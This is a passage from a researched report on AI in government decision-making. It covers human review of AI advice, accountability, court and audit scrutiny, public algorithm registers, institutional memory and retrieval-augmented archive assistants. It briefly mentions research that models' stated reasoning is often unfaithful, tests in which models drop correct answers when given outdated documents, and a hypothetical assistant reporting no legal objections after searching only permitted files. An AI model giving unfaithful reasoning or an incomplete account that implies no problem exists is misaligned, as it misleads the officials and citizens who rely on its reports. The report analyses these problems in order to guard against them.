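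Under these assumptions, an hour of checking flags corrects 12 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 7.7 errors. In the same hour, a reviewer without flags can search six case parts and would correct at most three errors, even if every part contained one. In the full simulation, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with flags, and flags kept an advantage under a wide range of other assumptions.

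But nobody has yet shown that a language model can flag SNAP errors this accurately, as Chohlas-Wood acknowledges. The combined method also checks only the flags in a flagged case, so any other errors in that case remain. No flag would reveal income from a job that the applicant never disclosed. The simulation also assumes that reviewers dismiss false flags, which the radiologists' results give some reason to doubt. A state could test this by adding known false flags and counting how many of them reviewers accept. Such tests are overdue because states are increasingly using AI in benefit programmes while advocates see little evidence of safeguards, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

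### Judging first and making room to disagree

A reviewer can also form a view before seeing the AI's answer. Green, though sceptical of human oversight in general, cites studies in which this improved people's use of algorithmic advice. In the heating case, the policy officer could read the evaluation's main results and write two sentences about them before opening the summary. If the summary differed from what the officer wrote, that would be a reason to look again.

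The method takes extra time, and people who have committed themselves to an answer may reject a better one. The Los Angeles caseworkers sometimes seem to have rejected better answers even without committing themselves first. A ministry can measure this effect if it keeps officials' answers from before and after they see the AI's. Suppose that in 100 test cases, seeing the AI's answer leads officials to correct 20 mistakes and abandon five right answers. The AI has helped overall, but the five cases are the most useful to study because they show which kinds of wrong advice persuade people.

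Reviewers also need time to disagree. If a briefing contains 40 claims and each takes ten minutes to verify, a full check takes nearly seven hours. An officer with one hour can verify six claims, so the manager should choose six that could change the decision and allow more time to resolve any doubtful ones. Without that extra time, an officer who finds a problem an hour before the minister's papers are due has a strong reason to decide that it is minor.

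Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval before staff override an algorithm. This may prevent careless overrides, but it makes accepting the algorithm's advice easier than rejecting it. Asking staff for one sentence of reasons whether they accept or override the advice would be more balanced. A target for the number of overrides would be a poor substitute, because staff could meet it by rejecting good advice. None of the experiments above tested protected time for disagreement, so the argument for it rests on the arithmetic and on how easily deadlines discourage objections.

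### When a name on the decision means something

A named official can fairly answer for an AI-assisted decision only if they have the legal authority to make it, enough information to judge the advice, time to use that information, and the power to refuse without punishment. Officials often have only some of these. The heating minister has the authority and can refuse, but reads the briefing the night before and cannot tell that the 12% figure comes from one region in one winter. The policy officer can find that out but has no power to stop the policy. An official who must approve 120 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has less than four minutes for each, less than Chohlas-Wood allows for checking a single flag.

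When the conditions for effective review are missing, naming a responsible person mainly determines who gets blamed. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. By the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies bore more responsibility because they had chosen to put the system into use. The investigators could have done better, and punishing them may have been fair, but it didn't address the decision to use the system.

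The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Agencies can also give an algorithm the credit and staff the blame. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing jobseekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" for human staff.

Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat an AI system as able to bear it. Public organisations hold their staff to account partly through rewards and penalties. Dismissal or a lost promotion matters to a person, but punishing an AI system would be meaningless because a developer can delete its memory or change what it responds to. Schmitz and Bryson attribute ethics sinks to the way institutions design and buy AI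 systems, and reject the idea that AI makes them inevitable. They propose a framework in which public bodies keep clear and fair lines of human accountability, make sure staff can verify the systems they use, and introduce AI only where it does not weaken the organisation's legitimacy or long-term stewardship.

The last condition partly concerns officials' power to refuse. Officials with different moral views correct one another, question instructions and occasionally blow the whistle. If AI leaves a government with fewer officials and gives them less room for judgement, the government may become less able to resist a bad order. Schmitz and Bryson do not test their theoretical framework on a working department. But it improves on simply naming a responsible human, because it requires that person to be able to verify the system.

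Official rules cover some of the four conditions. *Accountability*, a page of Australian government guidance on AI, advises agencies to consider whether the decision-maker can override the system, what they need to know about its limits, and how to leave the final judgement with them where appropriate. It also advises agencies to consider what records to keep of the decision-maker's reasoning when a decision calls for discretion. Such a record can help show whether the official weighed the advice or only approved it, provided the official writes it. If the assistant that wrote the summary also writes the heating minister's reasons, those reasons reveal little about what the minister considered.

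Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, though it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. According to the analysis in *Better together*, the article's main purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand a system's output, disregard or reverse it, and respond to anomalies. The article also mentions automation bias. Under a separate article, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act sets no minimum time for a review and does not require organisations to measure how many errors their overseers catch. An agency could therefore appoint a trained official with full power to override the system and still not know whether that official ever notices a mistake.

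For the heating grant, the ministry could divide responsibility by what each person controls. The minister answers for narrowing eligibility, the economist who opened the evaluation answers for the 12% figure, and whoever approved the assistant for policy work answers for how well it had performed in tests. The officer's manager answers for the hour allowed for checking. If the figure later proves wrong, an inquiry can ask the economist what the check involved and the manager why they allowed only an hour for it.

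## How can courts, auditors and the public test AI-assisted decisions?

Naming the people responsible for each part of a decision achieves little unless someone outside the ministry can question them. Courts can cancel a decision, but only if someone challenges it. Auditors, legislators and the public can examine unchallenged decisions, usually with weaker powers or less information.

### What courts already ask

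In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court ruled that it could not uphold a Securities and Exchange Commission order on grounds the commission had not relied on when making it. An agency has to defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time.

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a motorway through a public park in Memphis. The transport secretary approved federal money for it without explaining why no other route was suitable, and government lawyers later offered sworn statements to explain his decision. The Supreme Court told judges to review the full administrative record instead and ask whether the secretary had considered the relevant factors and whether he had made a clear error of judgment. If the record contained no explanation, they could require the officials involved to testify.

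*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The government expected drivers to detach the belts, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone, and the court found the decision arbitrary. An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how they lead to its choice.

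Under these rules, a US judge could ask whether the heating ministry had the trial evaluation in its record and had considered paying every household slightly less. The ministry could not replace the 12% figure with a better study after somebody sued. But if the AI assistant retrieved three files and the policy officer opened none of them, it is unclear whether those files were "before" the ministry when it acted, and excluding them would let officials shrink the record by reading less.

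These tests also work partly because a bad decision is hard to justify in writing. That is less true now that chatbots can simulate reasoning, a development Pasquale (2025) discusses in *Reason giving without reasoners*.

Italian judges have examined the algorithm itself more directly. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for schoolteachers whom an algorithm had assigned to posts, some of them far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues did better. The court required the education ministry to make the algorithm knowable, including who wrote it, how they built it, what it prioritised and which data it used. In another ruling that year, the court rejected a supplier's claim to confidentiality as a defence and required that a person be able to check and overrule the result. It did not object to automation itself. Italian legal scholarship takes a similar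 view. *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions* (Iorio, 2026) cites D. U. Galetta's argument that digital technology is a means of serving the public interest and not the goal of modernisation.

A ministry can meet the Italian standard with a sorting program that follows written rules. Nobody can yet fully explain how a language model weighs evidence, so a ministry would have to keep such models out of these decisions or persuade the court to accept a substitute for that explanation, such as test results.

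### The Model and System Dossier

Caputo proposes that US courts accept test results under certain conditions. An agency that adopts an AI system to make rules or decide cases would have to add a Model and System Dossier to the administrative record. Suppose the heating ministry also buys a system that recommends which applications to approve. The table applies Caputo's nine suggested elements to this system.

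| Element | What the ministry would record |
|---|---|
| System and role | What the system recommends, whether officials check every case, and how often they overrule it |
| Data | What the developers trained it on, and gaps such as few past cases from tenants who pay for heating through their rent |
| Performance | Error rates overall and for different kinds of household |
| Stress tests | Results with forged payslips and unusual cases, and the reason for using the system despite any weakness left unfixed |
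| Monitoring | How staff would notice worsening results, and what would trigger a review |
| Explanations | What the system can show about a single recommendation, and how reliable that is |
| Change log | Each retraining or change of data, with the reason |
| Responsibility | Who owns the system, approves changes and handles problems |
| Supplier terms | The ministry's rights to audit the system and switch supplier, and anything the supplier keeps secret |

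The amount of detail in the Dossier would depend on the stakes. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need extensive documentation, and one that sorts incoming post would need much less. People who challenge a decision in court could point to gaps in the Dossier, such as a known weakness that the agency never addressed.

### When an update changes the rule

A ministry that wants to change its eligibility rules usually has to follow a public procedure, but a supplier can update a model overnight. Caputo would require the agency to act when an update is "material", and suggests four kinds of evidence that it is: the update changes outcomes, such as the approval rate; changes which factors drive the results; affects some groups differently from others; or replaces the model's basic design.

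Suppose the heating system approves 70% of 100,000 applications both before and after an update.

| How households pay for heating | Applications | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through their rent | 20,000 | 14,000 (70%) | 8,000 (40%) |
| Directly to a supplier | 80,000 | 56,000 (70%) | 62,000 (77.5%) |
| All households | 100,000 | 70,000 (70%) | 70,000 (70%) |

A ministry that monitors only the overall rate would see no change. Caputo's check on groups would reveal the problem only if somebody thought to separate these tenants from other households. The tenants are not a legally protected group, so a standard equality check could miss them.

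The check on reasoning might reveal the cause, for example that the new version gives more weight to an energy bill in the applicant's own name. Caputo suggests running both versions on the same test cases and comparing the activity inside each model, though that activity is still difficult to interpret. The ministry could also replace the bill with a landlord's letter in each test case and see whether the recommendation changes.

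The safest method is to run both versions on the same real applications and count the decisions that differ. Here at least 6,000 tenants would lose the grant and at least 6,000 other households would gain it, so the count would be at least 12,000, even if nobody had guessed which group to examine. The count does not show which version is right, so experts would also have to decide a sample of the changed cases without seeing either recommendation.

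Caputo proposes that agencies set the threshold for a material change in advance, but a series of smaller changes could add up to a large one without any of them reaching it. If the threshold is two percentage points and each quarterly update lowers the tenants' approval rate by 1.5 points, the rate falls from 70% to 40% in five years without any update crossing the threshold. To prevent this, the ministry would need to compare each new version with the last one it disclosed to the public.

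After a material change, the agency would update the Dossier, publish a notice and explain the expected effects, which is less work than the full notice-and-comment procedure. But Caputo also argues that an update which alters the operative standard in effect amends the rule, so the full procedure should apply. The boundary between the two cases is vague, and it determines whether the tenants could object before losing the grant or would only be notified. In the heating example the full procedure seems right, because a minister who wanted to require a bill in the applicant's name would have had to change the rules.

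### Deference to audit

Caputo also proposes "deference to audit", under which a court would check whether the agency had produced the Dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. If it had, the court would presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win with evidence of a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but not with a general complaint that AI is untrustworthy.

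Caputo thinks that requiring agencies to explain each AI output instead would reward them for giving persuasive explanations of a system whether or not it works. Research on how often models' stated reasoning is unfaithful supports that worry. US courts have become less willing to defer to agencies, and in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Caputo expects judges to find deference to audit more acceptable, because an agency would earn it by following procedures that the law defines and others can verify. No court has adopted the idea so far.

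The presumption would put a heavy burden on a refused tenant, who would need the Dossier, an expert to read it and probably a lawyer. Where suppliers claim trade secrets, Caputo would let courts order confidential disclosure to the judge and the challenger's experts. The presumption would cover only the technical parts of a decision, so a judge could still have blocked the US health department's notices over their false citations, even if the department had thoroughly audited any model it used.

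If a court finds that a system is flawed, cancelling every decision it influenced could leave millions of people waiting for new decisions. Caputo would often let the decisions stand while the agency fixes the problem, unless the system had systematically refused eligible people. In the heating case, a court could order the ministry to reconsider only the tenants' refused applications.

### Cofone and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

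While Caputo's test concerns the system, Ignacio Cofone, a professor of law at Oxford, focuses on the reasoning behind decisions. He argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts and agencies still have a duty to defend that reasoning when they use AI, even though AI can make this harder. On this view, an agency that acts on a machine's inference about a family must be able to defend the inference as its own.

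His example is the Dutch tax authority, which for most of the 2010s used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. The civil servants who reviewed flagged claims were not told why a family had scored highly. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

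The algorithm was only part of the cause. Officials also demanded a full year's benefits back over small errors. Judges reviewed individual cases for years without stopping the harm because they accepted the authority's strict reading of the law, and the Dutch Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the practice until October 2019. Many parents also could not find out what the authority held against them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

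A Dossier would probably have exposed the use of nationality, since the authority would have had to document its data and compare results across groups. But it would not have helped a civil servant reviewing one family's file. A reviewer who knows only that the family has a high score has reason to be suspicious but nothing specific to check.

### Can a sound audit justify a single decision?

Suppose an audit finds that the heating system is right in 97% of 100,000 cases, and that 2,400 of its 3,000 errors are wrongful refusals. It refused 30,000 households, so 92% of its refusals are correct. That gives the ministry grounds for trusting refusals in general. But the same figure applies to every refused household, including the 2,400 that should have received the grant, so it gives none of them anything specific to dispute. If the ministry instead says that a household's income is above the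 limit, the household can respond with its payslips.

A speed camera's calibration certificate is also a system-level audit, and it helps to justify a fine because the camera measured that driver's speed, which is what the law limits, and took a photograph that the driver can dispute. But a risk score, however well calibrated, describes families with similar characteristics, not what this family did.

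A sound audit can therefore justify relying on a system to establish a fact or to choose which files an official opens first, but it cannot justify a refusal without a reason that applies to the household. Using a score to select files is harmless only if being investigated puts little burden on the family, and in the Netherlands an investigation could lead to financial ruin.

*The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026) considers two objections to this kind of position. The first is that if a machine reaches the same result as a competent human tribunal, it should make no legal difference which of them produced it. This assumes that somebody already knows the result is right, but a refused household needs to find out whether it is one of the 2,400. The second is that human tribunals are often opaque too, but that does not help the household either.

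Caputo suggests using AI to tell each refused claimant which findings led to the refusal and what evidence might change it, with safeguards against explanations that an agency designs to discourage appeals. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes software that checks whether an explanation is legally admissible. The software does not check whether the decision is correct, so a refusal that cited the right income limit but the wrong income could still pass.

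### Correcting errors without waiting for a lawsuit

*Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, Georgetown University, 2026) argues that US law relies too much on courts. Individuals have to discover a mistake and appeal, while powerful companies can use the same procedures to delay regulation. Cohen and colleagues would move most of the burden of finding errors to the agency.

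Agencies would publish monthly approval rates for different groups. Experts would decide a share of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation, and staff would review most appeals in batches to look for patterns. If they found a systematic error, the agency would reprocess every affected case, reverse wrongful refusals automatically and apologise. Applicants could speak to a trained representative, who could not change a decision but could flag it to the team that corrects the system. Agency leaders would have to go through their own automated processes as if they were applicants.

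For the heating tenants, this would be much better than deference to audit. One successful complaint could restore thousands of grants, including those of people who never appealed. In the Dutch affair, a duty to reopen every similar case might have spared many families from having to contest their own cases separately. The approach is weaker for isolated errors. If a clerk attaches the wrong payslip to one application, no pattern will reveal the mistake, and that household needs an ordinary appeal. Cohen and colleagues accept that the US Constitution probably requires some appeals, but they say little about which cases should stay out of the batches. They also set aside the cost of their proposals and how people might challenge them under current law.

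### What auditors and legislators need

Auditors can discover a lot from documents alone. Hubert (2025) reports in *Ga niet kapot aan je eigen overheid* that the Netherlands Court of Audit found the government had carried out no risk assessment for two thirds of its cloud computing projects, although its own rules required one. The auditors needed access to files to establish this, but no expertise in machine learning. In 2022 the same office examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed at least one of its basic requirements.

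To test whether a system works, auditors need the exact version in use, past cases with known outcomes, the logs, and permission to run their own cases. If a supplier owns the system, the contract must allow all of this. Cohen and colleagues also propose giving overseers the power to conduct on-site inspections and experiments.

Testing for discrimination may require sensitive data, because an auditor cannot tell whether a system treats dual nationals worse without knowing which people are dual nationals. Monterie (2026) reports in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* that in September 2026 the Dutch data protection authority told the finance ministry that the tax authority may use sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to check for discrimination. Cohen and colleagues propose stricter limits for an Office of Government Integrity, which would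 watch for misuse of government systems. Its staff could see who had used citizens' data and why, but could not see the data or change the systems, and a tamper-proof log would record everything they did. These limits make sense for an office with access to every agency's systems, but somebody else would have to run the discrimination tests.

Auditors also need protection from the people they audit. Caputo would combine audit units inside agencies, inspectors general, a central reviewer for high-impact systems, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Cohen and colleagues note that the Trump administration has dismissed most inspectors general. They proposed making their new office an independent agency because they doubted that Congress was a strong enough check. Eight weeks after the date on their paper, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that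 Congress may not protect the heads of such agencies from dismissal by the president. The GAO therefore looks like the safer place for this work, despite their doubts about Congress.

Legislators can summon ministers but have little time to read. Caputo proposes giving congressional staff an AI tool for searching the full record of a proposed rule. Staff could ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and how different assumptions would change it. In the heating case, a committee might learn how close the plan comes to the minister's own limit. The GAO or another body that works for Congress could run the tool, but it would still search records that the agencies had compiled, and it would help only legislators who want the information.

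### What public registers leave out

People can challenge a system only if they know it exists. Canada's federal AI register covers only 42 institutions, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Das and colleagues found that 24.4% of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Few describe how staff learn to interpret the results, and many do not mention that the system could make errors.

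The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, for example, draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Its entry contains almost nothing about what officers do with a flag, so a traveller cannot tell whether a flag is a hint or an automatic reason for a search. Chinook, which the immigration department uses to process visa applications, does not appear under that name. The department has said that Chinook does not use AI, which may explain why, but applicants have the same interest in how it affects decisions whether or not it uses AI.

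Canadian policy also requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a separate count that found published assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Some departments may still have good training and safeguards that they did not describe.

The Netherlands has similar problems. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that entries in the Dutch register are incomplete, that purchased algorithms are overlooked, and that the national guidance on algorithms is often unknown or too complex. A register would be more useful if each entry included the system's measured error rate, what officials do with its output, and how an affected person can object.

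### Examining published decisions with AI

Greek ministries, municipalities and other public bodies must post their administrative decisions, from contracts to appointments, on a website called Diavgeia, which holds more than 71 million of them. Many are badly encoded PDFs that software can't read reliably. In *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight*, Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) converted about a million decisions from 2021 into searchable text and tested a chatbot that answers questions about Diavgeia decisions. The chatbot cites each decision's official code, so a reader can open the original.

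The chatbot, which ran mainly on the now outdated GPT-4o mini, answered 66.6% of 500 automatically generated questions correctly. Antoniou and colleagues then asked it 20 questions about five organisations, such as how much each had spent and who had signed its decisions. It answered 14 fully and three partly. They reported 85% accuracy, but their own formula, which counts a partial answer as half a point, gives 77.5%. The chatbot identified every signatory but often added up amounts incorrectly.

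None of the five organisations had more than six decisions in the test, whereas Aristotle University of Thessaloniki alone has almost 25,000 in the dataset. The chatbot retrieves eight documents for each question, so it could not total the university's spending even with a perfect model. A journalist would do better to have a model extract the amount from each decision and use ordinary software to add up the amounts.

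Antoniou and colleagues also propose an "AI Public Decision Auditor" that would check decisions as officials publish them. It would look for unusual spending, missing signatures, contradictions with earlier decisions and suspicious clusters of decisions before elections. Nobody has built it yet, and false alarms could be a serious problem. If 1,000 of a million decisions were irregular, a tool that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 10,800 flags, of which only 800 would be correct. Journalists could start with the largest contracts, but the decisions name real people, so they would have to check each flag before identifying anyone.

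Outsiders can use the same approach wherever a government publishes its reasons and sources. A model could look up every citation in every new US agency notice, including the ones that a lawyer had to check by hand in the teen-pregnancy case. It could not have found the 2014 legal advice against Robodebt, because the Australian government had not published it.

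## Why do governments forget, and can AI help them remember?

Ministries can search files that the public cannot see, but their own officials often do not know the files exist. Allott (2025) describes a policy team at the Department of Health that the British government disbanded in 2011. Kathy Melling, a member of the team, spent her last weeks archiving its material. A smaller team was to carry on the work, but nobody arranged a handover. On her last evening Melling sent colleagues her personal email address, and within weeks the new officials were writing to her for help. They could not find the archive and seemed to be redoing the work. Melling believes the work would have been lost if she had not sent that email.

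### Pollitt's account of forgetting

In *Institutional Amnesia*, the public administration scholar Pollitt (2000) argued that public bodies were losing touch with their past just as computers let them store more of it. He described four ways this happens: officials never record a decision, lose the record, cannot get at it quickly, or do not think to look for it. A senior European Commission official told him that the Commission had plenty of past analyses, but that staff had no time to read them and moved so often that some did not know the analyses existed. Better search can help officials find records they have mislaid or forgotten, but it cannot help if nobody recorded the decision.

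*Is institutional memory in decline?* (Cosstick, 2021) lists the four causes that Pollitt blamed across his work: high staff turnover, constantly changing IT, regular reorganisation, and rewards for management skill over knowledge. At the Commission, ambitious officials moved about every three years, and deep expertise was as likely to hold back a career as to help it. Moving files to new software loses some of them, and electronic documents often survive without any sign of who wrote them or why. Britain's National Health Service went through five major reorganisations between 1982 and 1998. Pollitt wrote that after a reorganisation that large, new senior managers may know little of their units' history. One hospital chief executive proudly told him that she had removed all but one of the existing directors within 18 months.

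Pollitt admitted that nobody had done the research needed to estimate how widespread forgetting was, and he did not claim that it was everywhere. Dennis Grube, a political scientist at Cambridge, accepts some of the causes but doubts that there was ever a better age. According to Cosstick, Grube points out that the 1968 Fulton Report already criticised high turnover in the British civil service.

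### How many officials leave

Departures are easier to count than forgotten lessons. DeSilver (2026) reports in *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* that 348,219 people left US federal employment in 2025, 81% more than the year before, and that hiring fell by more than half. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) counts nearly 378,000 departures from 22 large agencies, using figures the agencies supplied. Both sources show that the workforce shrank by about a tenth. The Department of Education lost more than 40% of its staff.

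These figures probably overstate the loss of long experience. People with less than two years' service fell from 16.2% of the federal workforce to 10.3%, a drop of about 161,000 people, or two thirds of the net reduction. Much of that drop must come from reduced hiring. But someone who passed the two-year mark in 2025 now counts as experienced, and may have replaced a colleague with 25 years' service. A department that loses almost half its staff may also lose everyone who worked on a particular policy, which a national average would not show.

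The share of British officials who left the civil service or moved between departments fell from 12.7% in 2023/24 to 8.9% in 2024/25, according to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026). The institute warns against treating this as a lasting improvement, because recruitment freezes have probably left people with fewer jobs to move to. *Civil Service Statistics* (Markson, 2026) reports turnover of 6.9% in 2025/26, the lowest for five years, but that figure appears to count only people who left the civil service altogether, so it is not comparable with the 8.9%.

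Neither figure includes moves within a department, which the government does not publish. If the heating-grant officer takes a job on housing policy in the same department, the move does not appear in the statistics, but the grant team has lost the person who knew where the 12% came from. Senior staff move more often. Around a third of senior civil servants left or changed roles in 2022–23, according to Cabinet Office estimates quoted in Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*.

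### Files and shared accounts

In *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?*, Corbett, Grube and colleagues argue that Pollitt and others look for memory mainly in the wrong place. They call the usual view "static" because it treats memory as a single account that a department keeps in its files and procedures. In their "dynamic" view, memory consists of accounts that people tell one another and revise, drawing on documents. Many of those people work in other agencies or outside government. The researchers interviewed 40 people about four policies.

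| Policy | Interviews | Where people found the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-carbon homes, United Kingdom | 10 | In a joint body of government and industry, whose staff continued the work in a new company after ministers dropped the policy |
| Cooperation between justice agencies, New Zealand | 10 | In a shared secretariat with strict routines, and in what newcomers learned by watching |
| Family violence plan, Tasmania | 9 | Among officials who shared an office for two days a week |
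| Smart electricity meters, Victoria | 11 | Largely in the companies that installed the meters, and in a widely shared account of failure |

Victoria decided in 2006 to put a digital meter in every home and business, and left the work to the electricity distributors. Bills rose, installation costs escalated, and opponents founded a political party to stop the programme. The state's auditor-general reviewed the programme in 2009 and 2015, and criticised the lack of public leadership. That criticism became central to the story officials told about the meters and made it more credible. Other Australian states have since used Victoria as an example of what to avoid. One policy officer, who said that documents recorded the lessons, did not know who a successor could talk to frankly about what had happened.

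Files and people also tend to preserve different things. In *The contribution of narrative choice to institutional memory*, Scott, Lovell and colleagues (2019) say that files hold facts, figures and a possibly censored official account, while people remember fewer details but judge more frankly what worked. They add that a story leaves out details that do not fit it. For example, New Zealand's justice agencies have a reputation for successful cooperation. Crime and reoffending rates both fell, but the agencies missed the government's targets for them, and a newcomer who hears only the success story might never learn this. The interviewees in that case gave remarkably consistent accounts, but the agencies had chosen who would be interviewed.

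On Pollitt's view, the heating ministry should keep the trial evaluation with a note of who wrote it and why, and make sure both survive the next reorganisation. On the view of Corbett and colleagues, it should also keep people in touch with each other. They suggest mixing long-serving staff with newcomers, seating people from different agencies together, and linking key documents in an online record that people can edit, as on Wikipedia. For the heating grant, the easiest way to start is to name the economist who ran the trial in the entry for the 12% claim, and to update the entry when the economist moves.

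Britain's Foreign Office already combines the two approaches. Its research analysts supply historical analysis, sit in on policy meetings and keep records of them. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, told Allott that most other departments closed their historical sections in the 1990s to save money. He valued historical advisers partly because they could direct an official to someone who knew about a particular episode.

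None of these studies measured whether officials who remembered more made better decisions. Grube said in 2021 that researchers do not really know what happens when a government's institutional memory changes.

### How an AI system answers from an archive

Most AI archive assistants use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. First, software divides every document into short passages. A program called an embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. These lists form the index.

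When an official asks a question, the system turns it into numbers in the same way and compares it with every passage, often using cosine similarity:

Similarity = (*q* · *d*) ÷ (length of *q* × length of *d*)

Here *q* is the question's list and *d* is the passage's list. To calculate *q* · *d*, the system multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. A question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage at (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The system gives the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five, to a language model, which writes an answer and cites them.

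This helps officials who don't know an earlier team's vocabulary. Someone who asks about heating grants may find a file on "winter warmth support", which a keyword search would miss. But the score only measures how closely a passage matches the question, and even a perfect match can be out of date. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a time limit from 30 days to 60. Both versions get almost the same score for a question about the limit.

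### When the old evaluation matches best

Suppose a year after the heating decision, the evaluators discover that they had counted some households twice. Take-up in the trial actually fell from 50% to 41%, a fall of 18% instead of 12%. They publish the correction in a technical note about "participation in the residual eligible population". A new officer then asks the assistant, "How much did narrower eligibility reduce heating-grant take-up?" The scores below are invented.

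| Passage | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation: take-up fell from 50% to 44% | 0.91 |
| Minister's briefing: take-up fell by 12% | 0.89 |
| AI-written summary of the briefing | 0.88 |
| Correction: participation fell from 50% to 41% | 0.74 |

If the system retrieves three passages, the language model never receives the correction. It answers 12% and can cite three documents that agree. The officer would then miss the best reason to reopen the decision, which is that at the corrected figure of 18%, 7,200 of the 40,000 claimants who still qualify would drop out, well over the minister's limit of 5,000. Telling the system to prefer the newest document might not help, because a colleague may have generated the summary last week.

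Language models are also poor at rejecting an outdated document once they have it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions about medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies whose correct answers had changed. After a model had answered a question correctly on its own, they gave it a genuine document that supported the old answer. Llama then got 30% of these questions wrong, and Qwen 37%. When they told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Both models are now old, but the newer GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers in a similar test.

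A ministry's assistant may be more prone to this problem. Designers often tell such assistants to answer only from the files so that they do not invent things, and a general-purpose model is unlikely to know anything about one ministry's heating trial that could contradict the old evaluation. But the tests supplied only the outdated document, so they do not show how often a model would go wrong if it also received the correction.

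### Expiry dates and links

In a further test, Ahmed and colleagues gave four models old documents with 50 questions, dating each question first to when the document was valid and then to after it had lapsed. Changing the date alone made little difference. When the researchers also stated when the document had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave this date and in all 50 when a table did. Smaller models improved less.

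The heating evaluation therefore needs, besides its publication date, a field that gives the date its figure stopped being valid and names the document that replaced it. The evaluators cannot know that date when they publish, so someone has to add it later, ideally when they file the correction. The filing form could ask which claim the new document replaces, and the software could then mark the old claim and link it to the new document. Whenever a search finds the evaluation, the system would also fetch the correction, even if the correction scores low in that search. The expiry date should apply only to the claim on page 31, because the rest of the evaluation may still be sound.

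Tracking versions can greatly improve accuracy. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that VersionRAG, which tracks versions, answered 90% of test questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. Ahmed and colleagues tried a simpler method that moves newer documents and signs of replacement up the ranking. It reduced the errors by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points and depended on accurate dates.

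Deleting the old version would be a mistake even where retention law allows it. *TimelyRAG* (2026), which tests retrieval on successive versions of policies, includes rules that let some people remain under earlier terms. Households that applied for the heating grant before the change might have that right, so a caseworker handling an appeal would need the rules in force on the application date. An auditor would also need the original evaluation to see what the minister knew.

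### Objections and restricted files

Objections to a policy are often in an annex or a separate email, so a search about the decision will tend to find the final paper, with the approved reasons, and miss the objections. To prevent this, the ministry could link each objection to the claim it disputes and have the assistant return them together. The assistant would still miss objections that nobody wrote down. Catherine Haddon of the Institute for Government told Allott that concerns about public inquiries and freedom-of-information requests have made people less candid in written records. An assistant that finds no dissent should therefore report that it found none in the files, not that everyone agreed.

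Access rights create a similar risk. The system has to check what an official may read before it retrieves anything, because once a language model has used a confidential document, its answer can reveal the contents even if the citation is removed. But this check can also hide relevant documents. Suppose only the ministry's lawyers can read the legal advice on tenants who pay for heating through their rent. A policy officer asks whether there are legal objections to the new rules, and the assistant, which cannot search that advice, answers that it found none. The officer could then tell the minister in good faith that there is no known legal problem.

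A safer answer would state that the search covered only files the officer may open, and name the legal team as the people to ask. For very sensitive subjects, even this answer could reveal too much, so the ministry would have to decide which categories of file the assistant may mention. Permissions also need to pass to successors. If they belong to a named officer, the next person in the job will not be able to open the files.

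### When AI summaries enter the archive

Officials save the assistant's summaries in shared folders, where the system indexes them and uses them to write further summaries. Each round can lose a qualification. If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping the remark that the trial covered one region in a mild winter, the remark has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, chance of surviving three rounds. Meanwhile, the 12% figure appears in more documents, which makes it look better supported.

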